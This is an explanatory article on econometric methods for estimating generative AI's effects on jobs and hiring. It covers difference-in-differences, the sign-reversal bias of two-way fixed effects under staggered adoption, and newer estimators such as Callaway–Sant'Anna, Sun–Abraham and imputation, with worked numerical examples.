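# Measuring the labour effects of fast-changing AI when adoption is staggered and effects lag

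## What these studies compare, and how

Generative AI, software that produces text, computer code or images on request, reached a mass public when OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. Economists have since tried to estimate how it affects employment, hiring and pay. Most compare firms or occupations that adopted AI early or heavily with others that adopted it late or lightly, and check whether employment in the two groups diverges. Economists had already used the same methods to study minimum wages, job training and public health insurance. The methods are not well suited to AI because firms adopt it at different times, its effects on employment and pay take time to appear, and the technology itself keeps changing.

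### The missing comparison

To measure AI's effect on employment, researchers must estimate how many people a firm would employ today had it never used AI. Economists describe this using potential outcomes. For firm $i$ in month $t$, $Y_{it}(1)$ is headcount if the firm has adopted AI, and $Y_{it}(0)$ is headcount if it has not. The effect of AI on that firm is the difference, $Y_{it}(1) - Y_{it}(0)$. An adopter's records show only the first term, so researchers must estimate the second. They usually aim to measure the average effect among adopters, $ATT = E[Y(1) - Y(0) \mid D = 1]$, where $D = 1$ marks the firms that adopted. This average may differ greatly from the effect AI would have at firms that have not adopted it.

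Some economic effects are obvious without these methods. Massenkoff and McCrory, economists at the AI company Anthropic, give the example of the first weeks of the COVID-19 pandemic, when unemployment jumped so sharply that few other explanations were possible. They expect AI to be more like the internet or trade with China, whose effects are hard to separate from other changes in the economy. A simple before-and-after comparison would mislead in AI's case. Raymond and Dillon (2026), in *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand*, studied 5,414 large firms that could buy GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant. Technical hiring at those firms began to fall in March 2022, as US interest rates rose, ten months before the business version of Copilot went on sale.

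A randomized trial would settle the matter, because the groups with and without AI would be alike on average and the later gap between them would be the effect. Such trials exist, but mostly for workers inside a firm. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* pools trials at Microsoft, Accenture and a third large company, which gave a coding assistant to a random subset of 4,867 developers. Those with the assistant completed about 26% more tasks, with a standard error of 10 percentage points. Comparing developers in the same firm measures the effect on productivity but can't show the effect on hiring, which the firm decides for the company as a whole. If each developer gets more done, the firm might hire fewer of them, or it might build more software and hire more.

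To measure effects on headcount, an experiment would have to randomize firms. Hundreds of companies would have to let a researcher decide whether they may buy AI, and the control group would have to go without it for as long as hiring takes to respond. Raymond and Dillon call such experiments "generally infeasible", and withholding AI is hard even within one company. *Generative AI in Action* (2026) describes a trial in which the Chinese retailer Alibaba randomized an AI assistant among 5,940 customer service agents for four weeks, then gave it to everyone the next day, leaving no control group. METR (2026), a research organization that measures what AI systems can do, ran into a different problem when it paid software developers to do some tasks with AI and some without. Between 30% and 50% of them said they were holding back tasks they did not want to do without AI, and other developers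 declined to take part.

There are exceptions among small firms. *Mapping AI into Production* reports an experiment across 515 startups that randomized information about how other firms had reorganized around AI. Every startup, including those in the control group, received access to AI models and technical training, according to the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard. A trial in Kenya, reported in *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, did randomize entrepreneurs' access to an AI business assistant, and tracked their revenues and profits. Neither experiment provides much evidence about what happens to the workforce of a bank or a software company.

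### Two groups, two periods

Without a coin toss, economists fall back on panel data, which follow the same firms or occupations over time, and on difference-in-differences. The simplest version needs four averages. Suppose that a group of firms adopts AI in 2024 and another group does not, with these invented figures for average headcount:

| | 2023 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopters | 100 | 108 | +8 |
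| Non-adopters | 80 | 84 | +4 |
| Difference-in-differences | | | +4 |

If business was good everywhere, the adopters' growth of 8 jobs overstates the effect of AI. The 24-job gap between adopters and non-adopters in 2025 overstates it too, because adopters were already larger by 20 jobs. Difference-in-differences assumes that without AI, adopters would have added 4 jobs, as non-adopters did. They would then have had 104 jobs per firm instead of 108, so the estimated effect is 4 jobs per firm.

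Using non-adopters' growth as the benchmark requires the parallel trends assumption, which says that without the treatment, average outcomes in the two groups would have changed by the same amount. In symbols, $E[\Delta Y(0) \mid D=1] = E[\Delta Y(0) \mid D=0]$. The levels may differ by any amount. Baker, Callaway and colleagues (2025), in *Difference-in-Differences Designs*, stress that nobody can test this assumption directly, because nobody observes how adopters' outcomes would have changed without the treatment. The assumption also depends on the units of measurement. If the right benchmark is non-adopters' growth of 5%, rather than their 4 extra jobs, adopters would have reached 105 without the treatment and the effect shrinks to 3.

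Firms choose whether to adopt AI, and their reasons can bias the comparison. Baker and colleagues distinguish permanent differences between firms from passing ones. If a firm buys AI because it has always been a large, technical employer, this need not bias the result, since the subtraction removes whatever stays constant. It is more of a problem if the firm buys AI because it has just had an exceptional year, since its hiring would probably have slowed anyway and the slowdown would look like an effect of AI.

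These studies also make two assumptions that usually get less attention. The first is that firms don't change their hiring in anticipation of the tool. If they do, the "before" figure already includes some of the tool's effect. The second is that one firm's adoption doesn't affect another's outcome. If an adopter grows by taking customers from a competitor in the comparison group, the adopter's gain and the competitor's loss both push the estimate up, even though total employment may not have changed. Raymond and Dillon raise this as a limit on using firm-level estimates to draw conclusions about the whole economy.

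Even with the assumptions in place, a researcher has to decide whether to average over units, such as counties or firms, or over the people in them. Baker and colleagues illustrate this with US states that in 2014 expanded Medicaid, the public insurance for people on low incomes. Counting each county once, adult deaths rose by 9.3 per 100,000 in expanding states and 9.1 in the others, so the estimated effect is close to zero. When counties are weighted by population, deaths rose by 3.7 in expanding states and 6.3 in the others, so the estimated effect is a reduction of 2.6. Both estimates are correct, the first for the average county and the second for the average adult. Raymond and Dillon count each firm once, so their results describe the average firm, which may differ from the firm where the average employee works.

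### From four averages to an event-study graph

Real data cover many firms and months, and researchers usually hand the subtraction to a regression:

$$Y_{it} = \eta_i + \theta_t + \alpha D_{it} + v_{it}$$

Here $D_{it}$ switches from 0 to 1 when firm $i$ adopts. The fixed effect $\eta_i$ is a constant for each firm that absorbs whatever does not change about it, such as its usual size. Similarly, $\theta_t$ is a constant for each month that absorbs shocks common to all firms, and $v_{it}$ is what remains. This is the two-way fixed effects regression. With two groups and two periods, $\alpha$ is exactly the difference-in-differences, which is 4 in the example above. Callaway (2022), in *Difference-in-Differences for Policy Evaluation*, shows that it then equals the average effect on adopters, even if AI helps some firms and hurts others. With more periods and several adoption dates, $\alpha$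 may no longer equal that average, because of how the regression weights its comparisons.

A single $\alpha$ also hides the timing of the effect. An event study instead estimates a separate coefficient for each month before and after adoption, and plots them against event time, $e = t - g$, for a firm that adopted in month $g$. The coefficient for month −1, the last before adoption, is set to zero as the baseline. Later coefficients show how the effect builds. Researchers use the earlier ones as a placebo test of parallel trends, since they should be near zero if a tool has no effect on a firm's headcount before the firm buys it.

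In AI studies, the groups being compared were often already on different trends before adoption. When Raymond and Dillon lined firms up by the month they bought Copilot, the hiring coefficients were already falling in the year before purchase. Studies that compare occupations have the same difficulty. In *Partial Identification with Multiple Nonlinear Measurements of a Latent Regressor* (2026), the occupations that AI could affect most had gained employment in 2020 and 2021, when professional work moved online. Their employment after 2022 appeared to fall because it was compared with that inflated starting point. With the pandemic years left out, the estimate was 0.042 with a standard error of 0.114, statistically indistinguishable from zero.

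Flat pre-adoption coefficients are reassuring, but they are evidence only about trends before adoption. *Efficient Difference-in-Differences and Event Study Estimators* (2025) distinguishes a version of parallel trends that covers every period from a weaker one that covers only the periods after treatment starts. The weaker version is enough to identify the effect, and it does not require trends to be parallel before treatment. *Two-stage differences in differences* (2022) explains that the regression can also produce non-zero pre-adoption coefficients when trends are parallel, if AI's effects differ between early and late adopters.

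### Exposure, adoption and intensity

So far "treatment" has meant buying AI. In much of the literature it means something else, and results sometimes conflict because studies define it differently.

Exposure is a score for how much of a job AI could do or is observed doing. In one widely used measure, by Eloundou and colleagues, a task scores 1 if a language model alone could at least double the speed of doing it, 0.5 if that would take additional software, and 0 otherwise. Massenkoff and McCrory count only tasks that appear in actual work use of Claude, Anthropic's model. In computer and mathematical occupations, 94% of tasks are feasible by the first measure, but only 33% are covered by the second. Researchers use such scores partly because the main US surveys of jobs do not ask about AI, as Goldschlag notes in *Measuring the Economic Effects of AI*. They score each occupation and compare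 high-scoring occupations with low-scoring ones before and after a date, usually ChatGPT's release.

A high exposure score does not mean that anyone has adopted AI. In *Partial Identification with Multiple Nonlinear Measurements of a Latent Regressor*, the rank correlation between exposure and workers' own reports of AI use was only 0.28 across 333 occupations. Henseke (2026), in *From Exposure to Adoption*, found that exposure strongly predicts use across 35 European countries, yet the share of workers using generative AI ranged from under 3% in some countries to about a quarter in others. A score also does not show whether AI will replace workers or make them more valuable. The index in *Practice Makes Perfect* (2026) measures the overlap between human abilities and AI's, which is compatible with either outcome. The choice of score can also change the result. In *Who Uses AI?* (2026), the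 same regression on the same sample gave different results depending on which AI platform's usage data defined exposure.

Adoption is a firm's decision to use AI, and studies also need a rule for identifying it. Raymond and Dillon count a firm as adopting in the first month it holds a Copilot license. *A New Look at AI's Impact on Jobs* (Kharazian, Simon and Stevens, 2026) uses payment records from Ramp, a corporate card and bill-payment company. It requires at least $100 of AI spending a month for three consecutive months, which screens out one-off experiments. Both rules count a firm whose staff use only free chatbots as a non-adopter.

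Intensity is how much an adopter uses AI. Kharazian and colleagues measure it as AI spending per employee in the first three months. Spending $1,000 a month comes to $100 per employee at a firm of ten but only $1 at a firm of a thousand, so there is little reason to expect the same effect on jobs at both.

An exposure-based estimate averages over users and non-users, so it will usually be smaller than the effect of adoption itself. *Does the AI Productivity Dividend Diminish?* (2026), which studies productivity, gives one way to convert the first into the second. Suppose that 40% of more exposed firms and 30% of less exposed firms adopt AI, and that the two groups' outcomes differ by 1%. Dividing 1% by the 10-point gap in adoption implies an effect of 10% at firms that adopted because of their exposure. The result is unreliable when the adoption gap is small, and it is valid only if exposure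 affects outcomes solely through AI use. That is a strong assumption, because exposed jobs also tend to be jobs that people can do from home.

### Headcount and hiring

The outcome needs as much care as the treatment. Headcount is a stock, the number of people employed on a given date. Hires and separations (people who quit, retire or lose their jobs) are flows, and the stock changes only through them:

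headcount now = headcount before + hires − separations

Suppose a firm with 1,000 employees hires 30 people a quarter and loses 30. If AI leads it to hire 24 instead, hiring falls by 20%, but headcount is down only 0.6% after a quarter. A study of hires would report a large effect, while a study of headcount might find none. *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) uses this accounting to split the change in employment among US workers aged 22 to 24 into a part from hires and a part from separations.

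Hiring and headcount can move in opposite directions. In Raymond and Dillon's simple comparison by adoption date, Copilot adoption was associated with 5.1% less technical hiring and 1.8% more technical headcount at the same firms over the same period. Neither figure is a credible estimate of AI's effect. Adopters had hired heavily in the 2021 technology boom and then slowed down, but the people they had already hired stayed in the headcount. A researcher with only one of the two series could have reported job losses or job gains, depending on which one they had.

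Job postings record an intention to hire, before any hiring happens, and a drop in postings for one role may be offset by openings in a related one. Massenkoff and McCrory cite this possible offset in choosing to focus on unemployment, which captures harm to workers more directly. They acknowledge that unemployment can miss some harm too, because a graduate who never gets a first job may return to school or stop looking, and then does not count as unemployed.

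### Changing tools and late effects

A firm that bought an AI product in 2023 is using a different product in 2026. During Raymond and Dillon's study period, Copilot mainly suggested lines of code and answered questions in a chat window. By late 2025 many developers were using agents such as Claude Code, which carry out whole tasks while the developer does something else, and METR found that some could no longer say how long a task had taken them. A firm that signed up in 2023 has used both kinds of tool but has only one adoption date in the data. Raymond and Dillon accept that any one study covers a particular generation of product. In a review for Brookings, a US research institute, Jed Kolko warns that even robust conclusions about current models could quickly become obsolete.

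Staggered adoption and delayed effects also make these comparisons harder. Copilot spread gradually through Raymond and Dillon's sample, from nothing in January 2023 to 62% of firms by mid-2025, so there is no single "before" and "after". Effects on employment may also lag well behind the purchase, because firms have to work out what the tool is good for and then wait for people to leave or for a hiring round to come up. Kolko notes that earlier technologies took years or decades to show up in economic data. In mid-2025, a firm that adopted in early 2023 may be showing more than two years of accumulated change, while one that adopted that spring shows almost none. Averaging the two understates AI's eventual effect. Worse, researchers who use the early adopter as the benchmark for the late one will mistake the early adopter's continuing response to AI for the trend the late adopter would have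 followed without it.

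## Why two-way fixed effects can get the sign wrong

When firms adopt AI in different months, the two-way fixed effects regression uses early adopters as a benchmark for late ones. In a bad case, the estimated effect on jobs will be positive even though AI cut jobs at every firm that adopted it. Econometricians mostly worked this out between 2017 and 2021, when the regression was already in wide use. De Chaisemartin and D'Haultfœuille (2021), in *Two-Way Fixed Effects and Differences-in-Differences with Heterogeneous Treatment Effects*, found that 26 of 100 highly cited papers published in the *American Economic Review* from 2015 to 2019 had used it.

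In simpler letters, the regression is

$$Y_{it} = a_i + l_t + b D_{it} + e_{it}$$

where $a_i$ and $l_t$ are the firm and period constants and $e_{it}$ is the residual. Researchers usually read $b$ as the average effect of adoption.

### Two firms, three periods

Two hypothetical firms, Early and Late, each start with 100 employees. Neither would have grown or shrunk without AI, so parallel trends holds exactly. Early adopts AI in period 2 and Late adopts it in period 3.

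| Headcount | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 100 | 99 | 95 |
| Late | 100 | 100 | 99 |

The effect on Early is $E_2 = -1$ job in period 2 and $E_3 = -5$ jobs in period 3, and the effect on Late is $L_3 = -1$ job in period 3. All three effects are negative and their average is −2.33 jobs, but the regression gives $b = +1$.

The +1 comes from the two comparisons in which one firm adopts and the other's status stays the same. Between periods 1 and 2, Early adopts and loses 1 job, while Late has not yet adopted and loses none. The difference is −1, which equals $E_2$.

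Late adopts AI between periods 2 and 3, when the only firm to compare it with is Early, which already has AI. The comparison therefore treats Early's continuing losses from AI as what would have happened to Late without AI. Late loses 1 job and Early loses 4, so AI seems to have added 3 jobs at Late. In symbols, Late's headcount changes by $L_3$ and Early's by $E_3 - E_2$, so the comparison yields $L_3 - (E_3 - E_2)$.

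Here the regression weights the two comparisons equally:

$$b = \tfrac{1}{2}E_2 + \tfrac{1}{2}(L_3 - E_3 + E_2) = E_2 - 0.5E_3 + 0.5L_3$$

Putting in the numbers gives $b$ = −1 + 2.5 − 0.5 = +1. The effect on Early in period 3 enters with a minus sign, so the more jobs AI destroys there, the more positive the estimate becomes. If Early had lost 50 jobs by period 3 instead of 5, $b$ would have been +23.5.

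The lost jobs show up in the fitted period constants, which fall by 1 in period 2 and by another 3 in period 3, although nothing happened in those periods except AI adoption. Anyone who took the output at face value would conclude that business was bad everywhere and that AI had reduced the job losses.

### Goodman-Bacon's decomposition

The same thing happens with any number of firms and dates. Goodman-Bacon (2018), in *Difference-in-Differences with Variation in Treatment Timing*, proved that $b$ is a weighted average of every two-group, two-period comparison in the data. With $K$ cohorts and a group that never adopts, there are $K^2$ comparisons, so a study with 24 monthly cohorts averages 576. Of these, 24 compare a cohort with firms that never adopt, and 276 compare an earlier cohort with a later one that has not adopted yet. The other 276, which economists call "forbidden comparisons",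 compare a later cohort with an earlier one that already has AI.

Under parallel trends, each forbidden comparison equals

$$\text{effect on the later cohort} - \text{change in the effect on the earlier cohort}$$

The comparison subtracts only the change in Early's headcount from period 2 to period 3. If AI had cut Early's headcount by 5 at once and by no more after that, this change would have been zero, and Early would have been a good benchmark for Late. The problem therefore comes from effects that build up over time, which is how most economists expect AI to affect employment.

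The weights depend on the size of each cohort and on how much its adoption status varies over the panel. A cohort that adopts halfway through counts most, because it has as many "before" periods as "after" ones. Within a pair of cohorts, the clean comparison gets the share

$$\mu = \frac{1 - \bar{D}_{early}}{1 - (\bar{D}_{early} - \bar{D}_{late})}$$

where $\bar{D}$ is the fraction of the panel that a cohort spends with AI. For the two firms above these fractions are 2/3 and 1/3, so $\mu$ is one half.

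Two-way fixed effects can seriously understate an effect even when it gets the sign right. Suppose AI removes one job from a firm in every month the firm uses it. In a 36-month panel, two cohorts of equal size adopt in months 13 and 25. By the end, the early firms have lost 24 jobs each and the late firms 12. The average loss over all the months with AI is 10.5 jobs per firm, but the regression gives a loss of 0.5. Goodman-Bacon derives the general rule that when two cohorts adopt at points symmetric around the middle of the panel and every firm eventually adopts, the regression estimates a steadily growing effect as half of one month's growth, however long the effect has been accumulating.

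Real applications are usually less extreme. Goodman-Bacon reanalysed a study of how US laws allowing one spouse to divorce without the other's consent affected suicide among women. The regression estimated about 3 fewer suicides per million women, while the average effect after the reforms was closer to 5 fewer. More than a third of the variation behind the estimate came from differences in timing among the states that reformed.

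In a study of state minimum wages, *Partial Homogeneity in Staggered Difference-in-Differences* (2026) finds that about 20% of the regression's weight falls on forbidden comparisons. Those comparisons gave an average estimate of −0.006, while comparisons with states that had not raised their minimum wage gave +0.006. The two sets cover different cohorts and lengths of exposure, so the gap alone does not measure the bias. Callaway also used minimum wages as a test case, looking at teenage employment from 2001 to 2007, and found that newer methods gave somewhat different results from the regression, but not radically so. An AI estimate from this regression does not necessarily have the wrong sign, but readers cannot tell whether it does when a researcher reports only $b$.

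### Negative weights

De Chaisemartin and D'Haultfœuille (2020), in *Two-way fixed effects estimators with heterogeneous treatment effects*, reached the problem by another route. Instead of splitting $b$ into comparisons, they wrote it as a weighted sum of the effects themselves, one for each firm and period with AI. Grouping firms by adoption date turns these into the group-time effects, $ATT(g,t)$. Under parallel trends,

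$$E[b] = \sum_{(i,t):\, D_{it}=1} w_{it} \times \text{effect}_{it}$$

The weights sum to one, and each is proportional to

$$D_{it} - \bar{D}_i - \bar{D}_t + \bar{D}$$

where $\bar{D}_i$ is the share of periods in which firm $i$ has AI, $\bar{D}_t$ is the share of firms that have it in period $t$, and $\bar{D}$ is the share over the whole panel. This expression is what remains of adoption status after the firm and period constants have explained as much of it as they can.

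In the example, Early has AI for 2/3 of the panel and Late for 1/3. The share of firms with AI is 0 in period 1, 1/2 in period 2 and 1 in period 3, and $\bar{D}$ is 1/2. The three effects then get

- $E_2$: 1 − 2/3 − 1/2 + 1/2 = 1/3
- $E_3$: 1 − 2/3 − 1 + 1/2 = −1/6
- $L_3$: 1 − 1/3 − 1 + 1/2 = 1/6

These add up to 1/3. Dividing each by that total gives weights of 1, −0.5 and 0.5, the same as before.

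In this formula, an effect gets a negative weight when $\bar{D}_i + \bar{D}_t$ exceeds $1 + \bar{D}$. This happens for a firm that has had AI for most of the panel, in a period when most other firms have it too. The negative weights therefore fall on the long-run effects on early adopters, which are the effects people most want to know in AI research.

Copilot spread to 62% of Raymond and Dillon's firms. Suppose that adoption rose in a straight line from January 2023 to June 2025 and that a panel covered only those 30 months. By June 2025, the effect at any firm that had adopted by about October 2023 would carry a negative weight, even though 38% of firms had never adopted. Starting the panel in January 2021 would be just enough to make every weight positive, because early adopters would have spent a smaller share of the panel with AI. But the longer panel would also include the 2021 technology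 hiring boom, which makes parallel trends harder to believe.

Researchers can calculate these weights before looking at outcomes, since they depend only on who adopted when. De Chaisemartin and D'Haultfœuille examined data on the number of newspapers in US counties and turnout at presidential elections. They found that more than half of the weights were negative and that the negative weights summed to −0.53. The treatment in that data was a count rather than a switch from 0 to 1, which makes negative weights more likely.

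### When the regression is safe

If AI has the same effect at every firm in every period, $b$ equals that effect, because the weights sum to one. $b$ also has the right sign if the effect differs between firms but stays constant over time at each firm. In that case $E_3$ equals $E_2$, and the formula becomes $0.5E_2 + 0.5L_3$, an ordinary average. De Chaisemartin and D'Haultfœuille point out that this weaker condition rules out effects that vary with calendar time as well as effects that build up after adoption. The condition would fail for AI even if firms adjusted instantly, because a product upgrade can change the effect on every existing user at once.

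A single adoption date is also safe if some firms never adopt. Later adopters are then never compared with firms that already have AI, and $b$ is the average effect on adopters even when effects vary. Studies that treat ChatGPT's release as one common shock therefore avoid forbidden comparisons, though they have other problems.

With staggered dates, the bias shrinks as the number of never-adopters grows. Adding never-adopters with flat headcount to the two-firm example and recalculating the weights gives:

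| Never-adopters | Weight on $E_2$ | Weight on $E_3$ | Weight on $L_3$ | $b$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | −0.50 | 0.50 | +1.00 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.50 | −1.00 |
| 10 | 0.29 | 0.21 | 0.50 | −1.86 |
| 100 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | −1.99 |

Adding one never-adopter is enough to correct the sign, but the estimate then gives no weight to $E_3$, the largest effect. With 100 never-adopters, the estimate is close to −2. That is a sensible figure, though it differs from the earlier −2.33 because it counts each firm equally. Early lost an average of 3 jobs over its two periods with AI and Late lost 1, so the average loss per firm is 2.

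The two diagnostics can also disagree. In the row with one never-adopter, forbidden comparisons still carry a sixth of the weight, yet no effect has a negative weight. A large share of forbidden comparisons is therefore a warning, but it does not prove that the sign is at risk.

Even when all the weights are positive, the regression sets them according to when firms adopted, so the result need not match any average a policymaker would want. In Goodman-Bacon's example with an early cohort, a late cohort and an untreated group, doubling the panel's length by adding periods at the end cut the weight on the comparison between the early cohort and the untreated group from 0.365 to 0.24. It raised the weight on the comparison between the late cohort and the untreated group from 0.202 to 0.43. An AI study updated with another year of data could therefore report a different effect solely because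 the weights changed. The direction of the error also depends on which firms adopt first. If the firms with the most to gain adopt at the very start of the panel, they get less weight than their numbers warrant and $b$ understates the average effect.

### Leads and lags

An obvious response is to stop asking for a single number. The event-study regression replaces $b$ with a coefficient for each event time:

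$$Y_{it} = a_i + l_t + \sum_{e \neq -1} b_e \, \mathbf{1}\{t - g_i = e\} + u_{it}$$

The indicator is 1 when firm $i$ is $e$ periods from its adoption date $g_i$, and $u_{it}$ is the residual. The coefficients for negative $e$ are the leads and the rest are the lags. This specification allows effects to grow over time, as long as they follow the same path in every cohort.

*Estimating dynamic treatment effects in event studies with heterogeneous treatment effects* (Sun and Abraham, 2021) shows that if cohorts' effects follow different paths, the coefficient for one event time can pick up effects from others. Under parallel trends, the coefficient on each lag is the sum of two parts. The first is a weighted sum of the cohorts' effects at that event time, with weights that sum to one. The second is a weighted sum of their effects at other event times, with weights that sum to zero. The second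 part cancels if all cohorts respond alike, but generally not otherwise, and it also enters the coefficients on the leads.

A small change to the example produces a false pre-trend. Add one firm that never adopts, and let Late lose 6 jobs in its first period with AI instead of 1, perhaps because it bought a more capable product. Headcount at all three firms is still perfectly flat before adoption. The regression has only one coefficient for "first period with AI", though, and the two adopters' effects differ by 5 jobs. It settles on −3.5 for both, and some of the misfit spills into the firm and period constants. From there it reaches the coefficient for two periods before adoption, which works out to

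$$b_{-2} = 0.4 \times (E_2 - L_3) = 0.4 \times (-1 + 6) = +2$$

On the graph, adopters seem to have had two more employees two periods before adoption than one period before. A careful researcher would conclude that these firms were already shrinking and might throw out a valid design. Contamination can also cancel a real pre-trend and make the leads look flat, in which case the researcher might accept an invalid one.

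Some pre-trends in AI studies are certainly real. For example, technical hiring fell at the firms Raymond and Dillon studied before those firms could buy Copilot. But when early and late adopters bought quite different tools, the leads from this regression, whether sloping or flat, can't show whether parallel trends holds.

How much contamination matters depends on the data. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Hull and Kolesár (2021), in *Contamination Bias in Linear Regressions*, showed that it can arise whenever a regression with controls estimates the effects of several mutually exclusive treatments, even if the treatments were randomly assigned. They reanalysed Project STAR, a trial that randomized students within schools to small classes, classes with a teaching aide or ordinary classes. The effects varied enough between schools to make a sizeable bias possible, but the actual bias was minimal because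 the variation was largely unrelated to the contamination weights. The bias may be larger for AI adoption, because a firm's adoption date determines both its weights and which generation of product it starts with.

*Revisiting Event Study Designs* (2021) also proves that when every firm eventually adopts, an event-study regression with the full set of leads and lags has no unique solution. Suppose that each firm's headcount is $t - g$, the number of periods since it adopted. That could be an effect of one extra job per period, or it could be a firm constant of $-g$ plus a calendar trend of $t$ unrelated to AI, and no amount of data can separate the two. Statistical software may still return estimates after dropping one more coefficient, and the resulting graph can slope before adoption even when parallel trends holds. Including firms that never adopt solves this problem because their headcount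 shows the calendar trend. But such firms are becoming scarce among large employers of programmers, and the estimators designed for staggered adoption also need untreated firms.

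## Estimators built for staggered adoption

From about 2018, econometricians published several estimators that leave out the forbidden comparisons. All of them compare adopters only with firms that have not yet adopted AI or never do. They differ in which untreated observations they use and how they average the results, and these choices matter more as fewer firms remain without AI.

### One cohort and one period at a time

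Callaway and Sant'Anna (2018), in *Difference-in-Differences with Multiple Time Periods and an Application on the Minimum Wage*, first define the effects they want, the group-time effects, and then work out how to estimate each one. For the cohort that adopted in period $g$, they take the change in average headcount from period $g-1$, the last before adoption, to period $t$. They then subtract the change over the same span among firms without AI:

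$$ATT(g,t) = E[Y_t - Y_{g-1} \mid G = g] - E[Y_t - Y_{g-1} \mid \text{no AI by } t]$$

The second term can be limited to firms that never adopt, or it can also include firms that adopt after $t$, in which case it is called the not-yet-treated comparison. Both versions exclude firms that already have AI.

The change is always measured from $g-1$, however late $t$ is, because that is the last period in which the cohort had no AI. Under parallel trends, a researcher can estimate the headcount the cohort would have had without AI by starting from its headcount in $g-1$ and adding the comparison group's change in each later period.

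In the two-firm example, where Early's headcount goes 100, 99, 95 and Late's goes 100, 100, 99, the method recovers $E_2$ = −1 by comparing Early with Late in period 2. By period 3 both firms have AI and there is nothing left to compare them with. The method therefore gives no estimate of $E_3$ or $L_3$, whereas two-way fixed effects gave +1 for the average of all three. Adding a third firm, Never, which stays at 100 employees and does not adopt, recovers every effect:

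| Effect | Adopter's change since $g-1$ | Never's change | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| $E_2$ | 99 − 100 = −1 | 0 | −1 |
| $E_3$ | 95 − 100 = −5 | 0 | −5 |
| $L_3$ | 99 − 100 = −1 | 0 | −1 |

Two of the three estimates now depend entirely on Never. If Never had lost 3 jobs in period 3 because a client left, $E_3$ would be −2 and $L_3$ would be +2, so AI would again seem to create jobs at Late. Real studies have many non-adopters, so one firm's bad luck has little effect on the average, but the estimates will still be biased if employment at adopters would have followed a different trend from employment at non-adopters even without AI.

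If adopters and non-adopters differ in size or industry, a researcher can assume parallel trends only among similar firms. The software guide *Introduction to DiD with Multiple Time Periods* (Callaway and Sant'Anna, 2025) lists three ways to do this. The first predicts adopters' growth without AI from the growth of non-adopters with the same characteristics. The second gives more weight to non-adopters that resemble adopters. The third, called "doubly robust", combines the two and needs only one of the underlying models to be right.

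### Choosing an average

A 36-month panel with a new cohort in each of the last 24 months has 300 group-time effects, far too many to read one by one. Researchers usually average them by event time, cohort or calendar time. In the example with Never, the results are:

| Average | Result |
|---|---|
| By event time | −1 in the period of adoption, −5 one period later |
| By cohort | −3 for Early, −1 for Late |
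| By calendar time | −1 in period 2, −3 in period 3 |

Averaging by event time shows how the effect builds up after adoption. Averaging by cohort shows whether early adopters respond differently from late ones, for example because the firms with the most to gain adopted first. Averaging by calendar time is useful if the effect depends on the date, as it might in a recession. For a single number, Callaway and Sant'Anna recommend averaging within each cohort and then across cohorts, weighted by size. Here that gives −2. Two-way fixed effects came close to that figure only once the panel included 100 never-adopters.

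Event-time averages can change simply because different cohorts contribute to them, and this weakness matters for AI. In the example, the average for one period after adoption includes only Early, because the data end before Late reaches that point. If Late had lost 11 jobs on adoption instead of 1, the averages would be −6 followed by −5, which looks like the start of a recovery even though neither firm regained a job. Researchers can avoid this by including only cohorts they observe at every event time on the graph, but they must then drop the most recent adopters.

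### Interactions, imputation and switchers

Sun and Abraham keep the event-study regression but give every cohort its own set of coefficients:

$$Y_{it} = a_i + l_t + \sum_g \sum_{e \neq -1} \delta_{g,e}\, \mathbf{1}\{g_i = g\}\, \mathbf{1}\{t - g = e\} + u_{it}$$

Here $\delta_{g,e}$ is the effect on cohort $g$ at event time $e$. The researcher then averages these effects across cohorts, weighting each cohort by its share of the firms observed at that event time. In the earlier case where Late lost 6 jobs on adoption and Early lost 1, separate coefficients give the right figure for each firm, and the false pre-trend disappears. The comparison group is the firms that never adopt. If there are none, it is the last cohort to adopt, and the researcher discards the data from that cohort's adoption date onwards.

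The first stage in *Two-stage differences in differences* estimates the firm constants $a_i$ and period constants $l_t$ using only observations without AI (never-adopters in every period and adopters before they adopt). For a firm with AI, $a_i + l_t$ predicts what its headcount would have been without AI. The second stage subtracts this prediction from actual headcount and averages the differences, overall or by event time. Borusyak, Jaravel and Spiess developed the same idea under the name imputation. Their point estimates are identical, but they calculate standard errors differently. Imputation also fails in the two-firm example because, without Never, period 3 has no untreated observation from which to estimate $l_3$.

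De Chaisemartin and D'Haultfœuille's 2020 estimator takes each pair of consecutive periods and compares firms that adopt AI between them with firms that have no AI in either. With Never in the data, this gives −1 for Early in period 2 and −1 for Late in period 3. It measures only the immediate effect, so it misses $E_3$. Their later estimator follows adopters for longer and recovers $E_3$. For staggered adoption without control variables, this later estimator gives the same results as the not-yet-treated version of Callaway and Sant'Anna's.

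This approach can handle firms that give up AI, whereas the others assume that adoption is permanent. The 2020 estimator compares firms that cancel their subscriptions with firms that keep them, which is valid only if past AI use does not affect current outcomes. That is doubtful for employment, because a firm that cancels does not immediately return to its previous staffing level.

### Assumptions, precision and data

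All of these methods still need parallel trends, but over different periods. Callaway and Sant'Anna's version with never-adopters needs them only from adoption onwards, because it measures every effect relative to the single period $g-1$. Imputation also needs them in earlier periods, because its baseline uses all of a firm's pre-adoption data. That makes the baseline less sensitive to one odd month but more sensitive to a long-running difference in trends. Suppose that adopters were already gaining one job a month relative to non-adopters for the year before adoption, and that this continued. If AI had no effect, the never-adopter version would be wrong by 1 job in the month of adoption and imputation by 6.5. This is a serious concern for an AI study whose data begin in the 2021 hiring boom. Callaway and Sant'Anna's not-yet-treated version is somewhere in between, since it uses more firms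 for comparison but needs some pre-adoption trends to be parallel.

The extra data make imputation more precise. *Two-stage differences in differences* compares the estimators in simulations that assigned fictitious laws to US states in 42 years of wage data. Even when the laws had the same effect everywhere, so that two-way fixed effects was valid, the two-stage method had standard errors about as small as that regression's. The other new methods tended to have much larger ones. In real applications, Callaway and Sant'Anna's estimator gave large standard errors when there were many cohorts, and Sun and Abraham's and de Chaisemartin and D'Haultfœuille's did relatively poorly when many cohorts were small. This comparison comes from the developers of one of the competing methods, but the same problems could arise in studies of AI, since monthly adoption data produce many cohorts, some of them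 tiny. Researchers can merge months into quarters or half-years, though this makes adoption dates less exact.

The basic versions of these estimators also assume that firms do not act in anticipation of adoption. A researcher who knows roughly how far ahead firms act can use an earlier baseline. This is hard to know for AI, because firms may respond to news about its future capabilities years before they use it.

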